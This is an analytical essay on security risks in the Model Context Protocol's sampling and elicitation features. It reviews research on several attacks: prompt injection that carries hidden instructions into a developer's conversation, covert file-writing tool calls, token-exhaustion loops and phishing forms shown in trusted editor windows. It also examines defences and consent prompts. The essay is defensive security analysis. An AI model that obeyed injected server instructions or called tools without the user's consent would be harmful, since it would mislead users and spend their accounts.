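A requested completion can leak data only if it contains something the server didn't already have. If the prompt consists of the server's own text, the model has no access to the developer's passwords and can't reveal them, however the prompt is worded. For a leak to happen, the host has to add the data to the prompt or let the model fetch it with a tool.

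The context field lets a server request the first of these. The example request in the Model Context Protocol draft chapter on sampling still sets this field to the deprecated value "thisServer". A developer who copied the example would request context without deciding to.

A host could also add private data to the prompt by accident. It might run the server's prompt as another turn in the developer's existing conversation, or put its usual system prompt before it, which could contain folder names or saved notes about the user. A server could not know in advance whether a host does this, but a hostile one could find out by trying.

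Unit 42 lists data theft among the possible consequences of sampling. None of its three demonstrations took any data, however.

### The completion enters the user's conversation

A server usually puts the completion into its tool result, and the host adds that result to the conversation. Unit 42's second attack used this route. The server's prompt told the model to include an instruction in its answer. The server then returned the answer as its tool result, and the instruction became part of the developer's conversation. When the researchers next asked, without using any tools, for improvements to the code, the assistant gave eight suggestions in the style of a pirate.

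Unlike pirate talk, an instruction to recommend a particular software package would be harmful and hard to notice. It would take effect after the summariser had finished, so the developer might not trace the recommendation back to it.

The attack worked because the host kept the server's text in the conversation for later turns, where the model treated it as an instruction. The assistant's tendency to condense tool output may also have helped the attack. If it condensed this result as it had the story, the developer saw a short summary while the model still had the full text.

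But the server could have carried out this attack without a callback to the user's model, by writing the same instruction into its tool result.

### The model requests tools

In the third attack, the server's prompt led the assistant to use a tool called writeFile, which saved the response to a file on the developer's machine. The developer had asked only for a summary, but the host ran the tool anyway, without explicit consent according to Unit 42. The assistant mentioned the file within the summary, where a reader could easily miss it.

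This is less alarming than it sounds, because the malicious server itself provided writeFile, and a server running on the developer's machine can often write files there without a model's help.

Unit 42 points out that a different server, such as the commonly used file-system server, could have supplied the tool, though the demonstration didn't test this case. A summariser on the internet with no access to the developer's files could then exploit the host's access to them. Security researchers call a program in the host's position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks authority tricks it into using its own.

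Unit 42's description also fits two sequences of events. The model may have requested the tool while answering the sampling request, or the completion may have carried an instruction back into the main conversation, where the assistant then called the tool. The second would again be ordinary prompt injection through a tool result.

A server runs any tools it attaches to a sampling request. It could therefore reach the user's other services through sampling itself only if the host also offered its own tools to the model while handling the request and executed the model's calls to them without an adequate check.

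### The user pays for the tokens

The hidden-story attack required the least from the host, which only had to run the prompt. Unit 42 found the full story in the server's console output, which most users would have no reason to open. But the account would have been charged for the story even if the assistant had displayed all of it. One story costs little, so the larger danger is that a server could repeat the attack or request far more text.

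### A measured success rate for sampling

Unit 42's examples give no rates, but Maloyan and Namiot published some in January 2026. They tested 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 from existing test collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote 137 new ones for sampling and for attacks that spread between servers. For comparison, they also connected equivalent tools to the models without MCP. The last column shows the results with AttestMCP, their proposed defence.

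| Attack | Direct tools | MCP | MCP with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in data that a server supplies | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread to another server | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Injection through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Sampling had the highest success rate of the four, ranging from 58.3% on Claude to 72.1% on Llama. Maloyan and Namiot also report that servers using sampling obtained sensitive context in 42% to 61% of cases, depending on the model.

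The theft figures are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't describe what the test client added to the server's prompts or which tools it offered. A completion can't contain private data unless the host supplied it, so the theft rate would be high if the client put a secret in every prompt and zero if it added nothing.

The paper's headline claim is that MCP "amplifies" attack success by 23–41%. Its table shows increases of 16.6, 23.7 and 41.6 percentage points, so the claim leaves out the smallest. It also reports percentage points as percentages, though a rise from 19.7% to 61.3% more than triples the rate. In a separate comparison with earlier benchmarks, Maloyan and Namiot put the increase at 7 to 15 points. None of these ranges include sampling, because it has no baseline.

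All three models also date from 2024. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but nobody seems to have published a comparable test of sampling on 2026 models.

### Whether the tested hosts supported sampling

Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue probably didn't run sampling requests, which is a more basic problem with Maloyan and Namiot's complaint that these hosts don't mark a server's messages.

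*Example Clients*, the Model Context Protocol's community-maintained list of the features each application supports, doesn't show sampling for any of the three. In *MCP Sampling Support*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user complains that Visual Studio Code's Copilot has the feature but that it is "still missing" from Cursor.

The lists are not conclusive, because they may be incomplete and describe later versions than the ones Maloyan and Namiot examined. But it would be surprising if all three hosts had supported sampling and then dropped it. If they never supported it, there were no sampling messages to label, and the 67.2% came from a test client rather than from these products.

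The paper's mistake about who declares sampling also weakens one of its attacks, in which a server first declares that it offers only data and later begins requesting completions. The paper describes this as an escalation of the server's powers, but a client that doesn't support sampling cannot run such a request. The rule that clients declare sampling was already in the November 2024 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The paper says it covers "v1.0, December 2024", which matches none of MCP's dated revisions.

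*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless repeats the claim about labels and attributes the vulnerability to the protocol, although each host decides whether to mark a server's messages.

Some hosts do support sampling, so the risk is real. The community list includes goose, an open-source agent from Block, and the coding tool Amp. Among the five products in the October survey, only Visual Studio Code's documentation mentioned sampling. The survey treats a missing mention as inconclusive, but its direct test of Anthropic's Claude Code showed that version 2.1.292 didn't declare the feature.

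### AttestMCP and its cost

AttestMCP adds several protections to MCP. An authority run by a company such as Anthropic or Cursor gives each server a signed certificate that lists what the server may do. Every message carries an integrity code, a timestamp and a value that works only once. The client marks each sampling request with the name of the server that sent it. Data can pass from one server to another only with the user's permission. The extra checks add a median of 8.3 milliseconds per message when the certificate isn't in the client's cache.

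With these protections in place, the overall success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for sampling fell from 67.2% to 11.3%. The separation between servers has a price, however, which Maloyan and Namiot measured in a separate test:

| Separation between servers | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User must approve each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
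| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The paper describes user approval as AttestMCP's default, but the success rate it reports for attacks between servers is 8.7%, the same as for a host that allows no transfers. If the evaluation used that stricter setting, it would also have made roughly a third of otherwise successful tasks fail. With the default, the attack success rate would have been 31.7%.

The overall rates are also slightly inconsistent with the rates for the four attack types. Each overall rate is an average of those four rates, weighted by the number of scenarios of each type, but no set of weights produces both 52.8% without the defence and 12.4% with it. Weights that give 52.8% without the defence give at least 13.8% with it. The discrepancy is small, but it means the two overall rates can't come from the same mix of scenarios, and a rerun of the full evaluation should have used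 the same mix.

It's also unclear why sampling attacks fell so sharply. A certificate identifies the server that sent a request but doesn't show whether its operator is honest, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that a server with valid credentials can still supply malicious content. A hostile summariser that the developer has installed would be such a server. Marking its requests might help the host or the user, but the study tested the protections together, so the results don't show how much the mark contributed. The results also depend on the assumption that users read permission requests carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot expect some to click "Allow" out of habit.

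A standing instruction not to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation took less effort but was less effective, reducing attacks between servers from 61.3% to 47.2%.

### Rules that development kits leave out

Most host makers build on a development kit, so a protection in the specification may have little effect if the kit omits it. In *Compatibility at a Cost*, Yang, Bai and Lu (2026) checked MCP's ten official kits for such omissions. They divided the June 2025 revision of the specification into 275 clauses and classed only 59 as unconditional requirements. For each kit, their software extracted the code relevant to each clause, and a language model judged whether that code implemented the clause.

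The analysis found 1,270 missing clauses across the ten kits and classed 1,265 of them as potential security risks. Human experts checked a sample of 400 judgements about whether a clause was missing, and about 14% of the reported gaps were false alarms. They didn't do a similar check on whether the gaps were exploitable, which a language model also judged. That judgement ruled out only five of the 1,270 gaps, so it doesn't separate dangerous gaps from harmless ones very well.

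Yang and colleagues submitted 26 reports, and maintainers acknowledged 20. They describe the reports as a random sample, but 20 of the 26 concerned the Python kit. Because the kits' reporting channels are public, those reports left out how an attacker might use the gap, so an acknowledgement confirms that a feature was missing but doesn't show that an attack worked. The three reports sent through MCP's private security channel were all confirmed and are stronger evidence.

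The main example also has a weakness. A server should notify the client when it changes its tools, but the Python kit didn't send this notification automatically. Yang and colleagues argue that a malicious server could therefore add new instructions to a tool's description unnoticed. But whoever runs a malicious server controls its code, and could suppress the notification even if the kit sent it by default. Gaps on the client's side matter more. For example, the Python kit's client attached an access token to a request without checking that the right authority had issued it, so a token meant for one server could reach another.

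None of the study's worked examples involves sampling or any other callback, so the study doesn't show that kits mishandle callbacks. It is still relevant because MCP only recommends user review of sampling requests and limits on how often a server can make them, so a kit may omit either. A natural conclusion is that MCP should require both.

The study's counts suggest that this wouldn't be enough. Across the ten kits, 995 of 2,160 optional clauses were missing (about 46%), as were 275 of 590 mandatory ones (about 47%). If the labels are roughly right, the kits left out mandatory rules about as often as optional ones. Even a complete kit couldn't provide all the protection, since the host's developer still has to build the screen where the user reviews a request.

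### What a callback adds to ordinary injection

A hostile server can do considerable harm without callbacks. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a test server with a harmless documentation tool and a tool for sending feedback. The feedback tool's result contained instructions that looked like company policy, its description included a request for information from all the user's other servers, and several commercial agents complied.

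An attack can also work through tool descriptions alone. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, against malicious instructions in these descriptions. Five of the seven passed the descriptions to the model without checking them for such instructions. In some clients, users had to scroll sideways in the approval window to see everything a tool call would send. Huang and colleagues also cite MCPTox, a benchmark of 45 live servers, in which attacks of this kind succeeded up to 72.8% of the time on the most vulnerable model, a higher rate than Maloyan and Namiot found for sampling.

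Hosts often do little to stop the model once it has followed such an instruction. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline. These hosts did not independently check the model's choice of tool, or the values it supplied, before running the tool. They asked the user to confirm each call by default, but users could turn this off.

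An ordinary tool result is, in one respect, more useful to an attacker than a sampling request. The tool result enters a conversation that already contains the user's messages, results from other servers and the host's tools. A sampling request starts with none of these unless the host adds them. If the host keeps sampling separate from the conversation, an attacker who wants to steal an email would do better to hide an instruction in a tool result.

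Sampling gives an attacker some advantages over tool results. To steal data through a tool result, the attacker usually needs the model to make a second tool call that sends the data out, and the user may see that call and refuse it. With sampling, the completion goes back to the server as a normal part of the exchange. Sampling also gives the server's text the role of a user message, which may make the model more likely to follow it. It also lets the server use a general-purpose model at someone else's expense. A tool result can make the model write more too, but the extra text would normally appear in the user's conversation and wouldn't return to the server by itself.

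If a host runs each sampling request separately, with no added context or tools, the main new harms are therefore cost and misuse of the user's account. If the host adds context or tools, sampling gives attackers another way to reach the data and services that ordinary injection already threatens, and a more direct way to get the data out.

The published rates can't show how large that difference is. In Maloyan and Namiot's results, attacks through sampling had a success rate about 15 percentage points higher than attacks through manipulated tool results, but the two were tested in different scenarios. A fair test would give the same server the same goal on the same host, once with sampling and once without.

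## Token cost and nested loops

When a server requests a completion through sampling, the user pays for it, even if the host keeps private data and tools out of the request. Operators whose servers call a model with their own key have a reason to keep prompts short, because longer prompts raise their bill, but sampling removes that reason. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) warns that a malicious server could exploit this to run unrelated work, and even an honest author may waste tokens when the user is paying.

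### How a loop's cost grows

A model keeps no memory between runs, so each round of a tool loop has to include everything that came before. Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens, and each round adds *g* tokens, made up of the model's tool request and the tool's result. The model reads *P* tokens in the first round, *P* + *g* in the second and *P* + 2*g* in the third. Over *n* rounds, the total is:

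total input = *nP* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term covers the original prompt, which the model reads *n* times. The second term covers the added material. The model reads the first addition *n* − 1 times, the next *n* − 2 times, and the last once, for a total of *n*(*n* − 1)/2 reads.

Suppose the summariser now covers a whole project and has the model request one file at a time. With a first prompt of 2,000 tokens, 1,500 more per round and ten rounds, the total is:

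10 × 2,000 + 1,500 × 45 = 87,500 tokens

Only 15,500 of these tokens are new text. The rest is repetition.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) dates these prices to 9 November 2026. At these prices, the 87,500 input tokens for ten rounds cost $0.70. If the model writes 300 tokens per round, the output adds $0.12. Twenty rounds would need 325,000 input tokens, which would cost $2.60, nearly four times as much for twice the rounds.

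Providers reduce this cost by caching, or storing the start of a prompt for the next run to reuse. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. Reading it back on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens. If every round reuses the earlier history, the ten-round loop costs about $0.17 instead of $0.70.

But a cache works only if the prompt begins with the same text as before, and in a sampling loop the server resends the history each round. A hostile server could change the first line every time, so the host would store the whole prompt again in each round and never reuse it. This would cost about $0.88, more than without a cache.

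### Loops inside loops

The Model Context Protocol's sampling chapter describes completions as "nested" inside other server features. The nesting can go deeper if a host lets the model use other servers' tools while it handles a sampling request, because each of those tools can request completions of its own. A server can also act as a client to other servers and pass their requests on to the user's host.

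Suppose each call makes three more. Four levels then contain:

3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 calls

If each of these calls ran the ten-round loop above, the input would total 10.5 million tokens and cost $84 without caching. The developer's screen might still show a single request for a summary. If the host offered both recommended reviews for every completion, the developer would have to do 2,400 reviews. A fifth level would add another 243 calls.

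### Experiments with expensive tools

The main experiments on this kind of growth in token use tested ordinary tools or installed instructions, not sampling. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controlled an MCP server and changed only the text that the model could read. The altered tool withheld its result until the model had called it several times and written out a long list of numbers with each call. The experiment tested six models in a simulated agent. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large's average output rose from 87 to 57,255 tokens per task, a factor of 658.

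The final answers gave little sign of this. With Llama 3.3 70B on one set of tasks, the attack succeeded and the answer was correct 96.2% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of 98.1%. The factor of 658 adds up to a modest amount of money because the normal output was so short. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, 57,255 output tokens would cost $2.29.

In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 malicious tools to the 44 normal ones in a setup based on the coding agent Qwen-Code. Some of these tools returned an instruction to call the next tool, and the last in the chain sent the model back to the first. On seven programming problems, average token use rose 142-fold with MiniMax-M2, from 45,900 to 6.5 million, and 5.5-fold with DeepSeek-V3.2. In a separate test with a simpler agent, a technique for making models reason more briefly didn't reliably prevent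 the loops. It shortened individual steps, but the extra tokens came from the number of steps.

These factors are probably higher than a typical user would see. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a similar attack on a full installation of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. The attack was hidden in a skill, a package of instructions and scripts that users can install. Input grew by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4, depending on the model and the strength of the attack. The cost of a request rose from about $0.02 to as much as $0.29 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from $0.19 to as much as $1.01 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's most expensive run failed to return the expected result. These prices are upper bounds because they leave out caching discounts. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a script to produce the list of numbers, which reduced its output, but the repeated history still nearly tripled its cost.

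An attacker can also exploit a tool that the user already trusts. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who controls only a tool's results. In a small test, padding every result with 400 tokens lengthened the second, third and fourth model calls by 404, 812 and 1,214 tokens, as the formula predicts.

The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues had 243 runs on six families of models. The most expensive attack cost $3.40 at list prices and the most expensive normal session cost $0.025, but the normal sessions had a different task. They also report that total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. This ratio is hard to interpret because it is high for every loop that resends its history. The harmless ten-round loop above has a ratio of 44.

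Loops can also run indefinitely without a malicious tool. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit across 47 of them. One project called the model again whenever the model requested a web search, and added to the history each time. The loop ended only if the model stopped requesting searches.

A server that uses sampling has an easier task than most of these attackers. Its own code decides whether to request another completion, so it doesn't have to get the model to continue. But every request passes through the host, which can refuse it.

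### What each limit stops

| Limit | Growth it stops | Growth it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Token cap on each request | One very long completion | Long prompts and many requests |
| Round cap | An endless loop within one call | New calls, each with a fresh count |
| Rate limit | A burst of requests | A slow loop that runs all night |
| Depth limit | Ever deeper nesting | Any number of calls at the permitted levels |
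| Single shared budget | Total spending above the budget | Waste within the budget |

MCP's mandatory token limit covers only output, so it doesn't restrict the 87,500 input tokens. The limit can also be very high. The screenshot server described earlier allows 131,072 tokens, and a completion that used all of them would cost $5.24.

Where a round cap runs matters as much as its size. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation for the Ruby kit, the layer that lets new servers work with older clients stops after eight rounds. That would cut the example from 87,500 input tokens to 58,000. But this layer runs on the server, where a hostile operator can remove it, so it protects users only from an honest author's mistakes. The client's cap is safer, but its usual default of ten rounds would allow the whole example to run.

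Rate limits have been easier to apply since July 2026. According to Model Context Protocol's release announcement, remote calls now carry headers with the method and name, so a company's gateway can count calls to the summariser without reading their contents. However, the number of calls is a poor measure of cost, because one call can cost a hundred times as much as another.

A depth limit of two would reduce the 120 nested calls to 12. If each call made fifty more instead of three, the same limit would still allow 2,550.

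### Why separate limits fail

Using several of these limits together helps less than one might expect if each level sets its own, because the limits multiply. Suppose every level allows ten rounds and each round makes one nested call. The fourth level can then contain 10,000 calls without any loop exceeding its limit. Lee and colleagues' agents were limited to 1,000 turns per session and a tool-call depth of 20 per turn, which allowed the 142-fold increase.

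Engineers of distributed systems face the same problem with retries. If four services in a chain each try a failing call three times, the service that the fourth one calls can receive 81 attempts. A common remedy is to limit retries for the request as a whole.

Deadline propagation applies the same idea to time. If a user will wait ten seconds and the first service uses three, that service passes the remaining seven to the next as its limit. With a separate ten-second timeout at each level, services further down could keep working long after the user had given up.

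A token budget can work in a similar way, except that token use adds up across branches. A service can give the same deadline to three others because time passes for all of them at once. But if a call with 30,000 tokens left gives that number to each of three nested calls, they can use 90,000 in total. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes an earlier design, Token Budgets, that uses a programming language's rules to prevent a program from copying a budget or spending it twice.

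The budget therefore has to be divided. If a call has budget *B*, spends *c* itself and gives its nested calls budgets *B*₁ to *B*ₖ, the rule is:

*c* + *B*₁ + … + *B*ₖ ≤ *B*

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that total spending then stays within the original budget. The proof starts with calls that make no nested calls, which can't spend more than their own budgets. If every nested call stays within its budget, the rule keeps the call that made them within its budget too, and this applies at each level up to the first call. Retries draw on the same budget, so they can't push total spending past it.

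For example, the host could give the summariser 100,000 tokens. The first call keeps 10,000 and gives 30,000 to each of three nested calls. Each of those keeps 6,000 and gives 8,000 to each of three more. Those nine calls each keep 3,500, which leaves 1,500 for each of the three calls they request. The host refuses those requests because 1,500 tokens is less than the 2,000-token first prompt. Twelve nested calls run instead of 120.

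Splitting a token budget equally between branches can leave one short while another has tokens to spare. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) deals with this by returning unused tokens to a shared pool and holding back a reserve, typically 10–15% of the total. Its monitor checks token use only between actions, so a single call can still exceed the budget before its token use is known. A host could prevent this by counting the input tokens before each call and lowering the call's token limit to fit the remaining budget.

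MCP's sampling request has no field for a remaining budget, but the host can track usage itself. Every completion from the user's model passes through the host, and under the July 2026 revision each request belongs to an originating call. The host can therefore count the tokens from all nested requests toward the first originating call, without relying on what the servers report.

Choosing how much to allow is the harder problem. Zhang and colleagues' defence checks prompt size, growth, the number of tool calls and total cost before each model call. It stopped all 41 recorded attacks in their tests. However, a fixed limit of five consecutive tool rounds also interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks of eight to twelve steps.

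In another test, 13 of 24 tasks finished on a fixed budget of $0.10, and nine of the 11 that failed had reached nine of their ten milestones. These failures show how easily a tight budget can waste nearly all the money already spent on a task. When the host could release up to $0.16 as it verified progress, 22 tasks finished, but this doesn't show that checking progress helped, because the budget was also larger.

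### Who bears the loss

With pay-per-token billing, the loss has no upper bound unless someone has set a spending limit. With a flat subscription, the user instead loses part of an allowance, and the company behind the subscription pays for the computing. Dong and Lu note that an attack could exhaust the allowance before the user's own task finishes.

The attacker can be a customer. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) considers a business software company that includes an agent in its subscription and lets customers propose tools. In one experiment, the customer added a tool that accurately reported whether a staff directory had finished synchronising. The customer then asked the agent to confirm that it had finished before stopping. Simulated updates kept arriving, so synchronisation never finished. Calls rose from five to 200, the experiment's limit, although the agent had already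 completed its real task. Five scanners raised no alerts on any of the 22 tools built for such attacks, perhaps because each tool was harmless without the matching prompt.

Billing also affects who has a reason to add limits. A company that sells a flat subscription loses money on every runaway loop, but a host maker whose users supply their own API keys doesn't, even though the host is the best place to set a budget. Zhang and colleagues reported their attack to the maintainers of MCP's Python kit, who replied that limiting how tool results return to the model was the host application's job. Zhang and colleagues also audited 95 public repositories of MCP servers and connection software. Only 17 contained any of the four kinds of safeguard, and one limited cost.

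## Consent prompts and questions to the user

A server that stays within its budget may still do work the user never agreed to. MCP relies on an on-screen prompt to get the user's agreement, and hosts differ in what the prompt contains and how often it appears.

### What consent to a callback would cover

A developer who lets the summariser run has agreed to let it read a file and return a summary. Under the Model Context Protocol's November 2025 overview, users should control the prompt, whether sampling occurs at all, and what results the server can see. Valid consent would need somewhat more than that. The last column lists the host's duties under the July 2026 revision.

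| What the user needs to know | In the summariser's case | Must the host show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The summariser, during a call that the model made | No specific rule for sampling |
| What text the server wrote | An instruction and the contents of the file | Recommended, with a chance to edit |
| What data the host adds | None, or material from other servers | No specific rule |
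| Which model runs, and how much it may write | A fast model, up to 300 tokens | No specific rule |
| What returns to the server | The summary and the model's name | Recommended for the summary |
| How long the permission lasts | One request, one session or indefinitely | No specific rule |

A developer who sees only the server's prompt can't tell whether the host has added private data to it. For example, the prompt "Summarise all the text above" looks the same whether that text is a source file or the developer's email.

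Duration matters for a similar reason. A permission that outlasts one request also covers prompts that the server hasn't written yet.

### Approval in current products

GitHub added sampling to Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, in March 2026. The release notes, *npm @github/copilot 1.0.13-0*, mention a new review prompt. According to GitHub's *Understanding MCP Servers*, as of May 2026, the user must approve every request. GitHub calls this a security boundary that stops servers from silently using up the user's quota.

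Visual Studio Code (VS Code) gives users broader controls. When *The Complete MCP Experience* (Kirschner, Peet and Leonhardt, 2025) announced sampling in the editor, users could choose which models a server could use. VS Code later added a log of sampling requests. These controls belong to what Microsoft now calls the Local harness (a harness is the software that runs an agent session), which Microsoft will remove in February 2027.

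In the replacement Copilot harness, the user approves sampling once per server. VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot* warns server authors that the older model controls don't apply there. Users who switch can therefore no longer use those controls to restrict a server to a cheap model or one their employer permits.

According to the same guide, Copilot CLI uses the same underlying software. The CLI may therefore have switched to asking for approval per server since May, although GitHub's own page described approval for each request.

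Microsoft also makes a Copilot extension for JetBrains code editors. According to Microsoft's *Unlocking MCP in JetBrains* (2025), the user can choose the allowed models for all servers or for one, with GPT-4.1 selected by default. Copilot then asks the user to confirm twice, once for the tool call and once for the model call. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the second prompt appears again when the same server makes another request.

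Many hosts avoid the problem by not supporting sampling. Claude Code, for example, lacked support when modelcontextprotocol.info tested it in October. Model Context Protocol's maintainers say the need for human approval is one reason sampling was hard to implement.

Approving each server once is convenient, but the user must decide whether to trust it when they have the least evidence. The summariser could send an ordinary prompt the first time and a different one later. If each request needed approval, the developer would at least have a chance to notice.

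This matters more in Copilot's Autopilot mode, where the agent continues without stopping for the user and VS Code requires the user to have approved a server's sampling beforehand. If an approval lasts long enough, one given while summarising a single file could let the server run other prompts during a later unattended session. A copy of some Copilot CLI documentation at git.cynarski.dev describes Autopilot as handling sampling requests "automatically" without a dialog, which could mean approving or refusing them. VS Code's rule suggests that the agent refuses requests from servers without prior approval.

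Hosts can also get the scope of an approval wrong. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix from 26 November for a bug that occurred when a server's name matched the name of a built-in permission type. Approving that server's tools also approved some of Copilot's built-in requests, such as shell commands. A fix from the day before corrected the approval prompt for shell commands, which in some editors had shown a description of the command instead of the command itself.

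### Twenty approvals for one request

With the two recommended reviews for each completion, the weather question needs four approvals, the ten-round loop that summarises a project needs twenty, and a Council of Mine debate, with its nineteen completions, needs thirty-eight. The original tool call needs a separate approval in each case.

The amount of text is a bigger obstacle than the number of clicks. The ten prompts in the project loop contain a total of 87,500 tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 65,600 words, or four and a half hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Only 15,500 of the tokens are new, and reading just those would take about 48 minutes.

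A host could therefore save the user most of the reading by highlighting what has changed since the previous round. The host would have to compare the prompt with its own record, because a hostile server could alter the history it sends back. But 48 minutes is still far more than anyone will spend approving a summary.

### Whether people read approval prompts

Studies of older software give little reason to expect users to read consent prompts carefully. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha, Egelman and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

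However, people don't dismiss every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about a website's encryption, but past only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Many users stop answering the prompts at all. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

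The 93% approval rate doesn't show that people click without reading, because most of what a coding agent proposes is probably fine. If one request in a thousand were harmful, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 99.9% of requests. To measure attention, a researcher would have to insert harmful requests and count how often users refused them.

The figures also come from ordinary agent actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A developer can often judge a one-line command at a glance, but judging a sampling request requires reading a long prompt written by someone else and guessing how a model will respond. Developers are therefore likely to review sampling requests less carefully, if anything.

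### Fewer prompts at better moments

Defenders of consent prompts reply that people would read them if software showed them rarely and at a good moment.

The browser study gives this some support. Firefox users continued past 33% of encryption warnings, less than half the rate of Chrome users. Firefox remembered a user's exception for a website by default, while Chrome warned again on a later visit, so Chrome users had more practice at dismissing the warning. But the two warnings also looked different, and Firefox's took more clicks to get past, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition.

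*More Harm Than Good?* (Jenkins, Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) tested how the timing of security messages during a computer task affects whether people pay attention to them. When a message interrupted people while they were transferring a confirmation code, 87% disregarded it. People paid more attention to messages that appeared at natural breaks, such as after a video or while a page was loading.

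A callback tends to arrive at a bad moment by this standard, because the server makes it during a tool call, while the user is waiting for something else or doing other work.

Hosts can reduce the number of prompts. Anthropic reported in 2025 that restricting which files and network addresses Claude Code could reach cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure does not measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

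Experienced users may also supervise differently. In Anthropic's data on autonomy, they approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This kind of supervision depends on seeing what the agent does, so it works poorly for sampling, where the server's prompt and the model's answer may never appear in the conversation.

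For sampling, the reply suggests a compromise between approving every completion and approving a server indefinitely. The host could ask once, when the server first requests a completion during a call, and let that approval cover the rest of the call up to a stated number of tokens. The project loop would then need one approval instead of twenty. The user would still be approving prompts without seeing them, but only up to the token limit and for a task already in progress.

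### Forms and the three answers

Elicitation lets a server ask the user a question. In the original mode, which MCP now calls form mode, the server sends a message and a description of the fields it wants, and the host builds the form. The fields can hold text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) rules out nested structures to keep the forms simple.

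The user can give three answers. "Accept" sends the contents of the form. "Decline" is an explicit refusal. "Cancel" means the user closed the form without choosing, for example by pressing Escape.

The distinction between a refusal and a cancellation helps an honest server, which might offer an alternative after a refusal. It can also be used to justify repeated prompts, because the specification suggests that a server could ask again later after a cancellation. A user who closes a form to get rid of it may therefore see it again. With the usual default of ten rounds, a server could ask ten times within a single call.

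Servers can also fill in answers beforehand by giving fields default values, which hosts that support defaults should enter in the form. If the summariser adds a "share this project with our partners" box and sets it to yes, a developer in a hurry may accept without noticing. The host must let users review and change their answers before sending them, but users as inattentive as those in the permission studies may leave a preselected answer unchanged.

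When no user is present, hosts usually refuse servers' questions. Copilot cancels them in Autopilot and declines them when the agent has no active turn. OpenAI's command-line agent, Codex CLI, has a setting that controls whether it accepts them. According to *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026), turning it off makes the program reject every question without showing it, which blocks any server that depends on the user's answers.

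### Phishing in a trusted window

Suppose the developer asks for a summary and the server replies with a form: "Your GitHub session has expired. Enter your password to continue." The editor draws this form with its own fonts and buttons, so to the developer it looks like a message from the editor, which may well have asked for a GitHub sign-in before. If the developer types the password and accepts, the client sends it to the server.

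An ordinary phishing email has to imitate a trusted program. Here the trusted program displays the attacker's message itself.

MCP prohibits servers from using a form to request passwords, API keys, access tokens or payment credentials. A phishing server is unlikely to obey this rule, so the client's duties matter more. The client must make clear which server is asking and give the user clear ways to decline or cancel. These duties are binding, unlike the reviews for sampling, so the specification, as written, gives users stronger protection in elicitation than in sampling.

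The client would have trouble detecting a forbidden question by itself. The available text formats are email address, web address, date, and date with time, with none for passwords, so a field that asks for a password looks like any other. A host could search the message for words such as "password", but the attacker could ask for a "workspace recovery phrase" instead. The host could also check the user's answer, since some API keys begin with a recognisable prefix, but most passwords have no such pattern.

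Showing the server's name helps only if the user can identify the server from it. A malicious server called "GitHub Sign-in" would seem more trustworthy with its name on the form. It would be safer to show the identifier that the user entered at installation, along with the server's address if it runs on the internet.

VS Code also tells users directly not to enter passwords or API keys in these forms. Its user guide advises them to approve only actions they understand, which is sensible but relies on the judgment of the person the attacker is trying to deceive.

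The prohibition also leaves out a good deal of personal information. Servers are free to ask for a name, email address or username, and one of the specification's examples asks for a user's full name, email address and age. None of these details grants access to an account, but together they would make a later phishing email more convincing.

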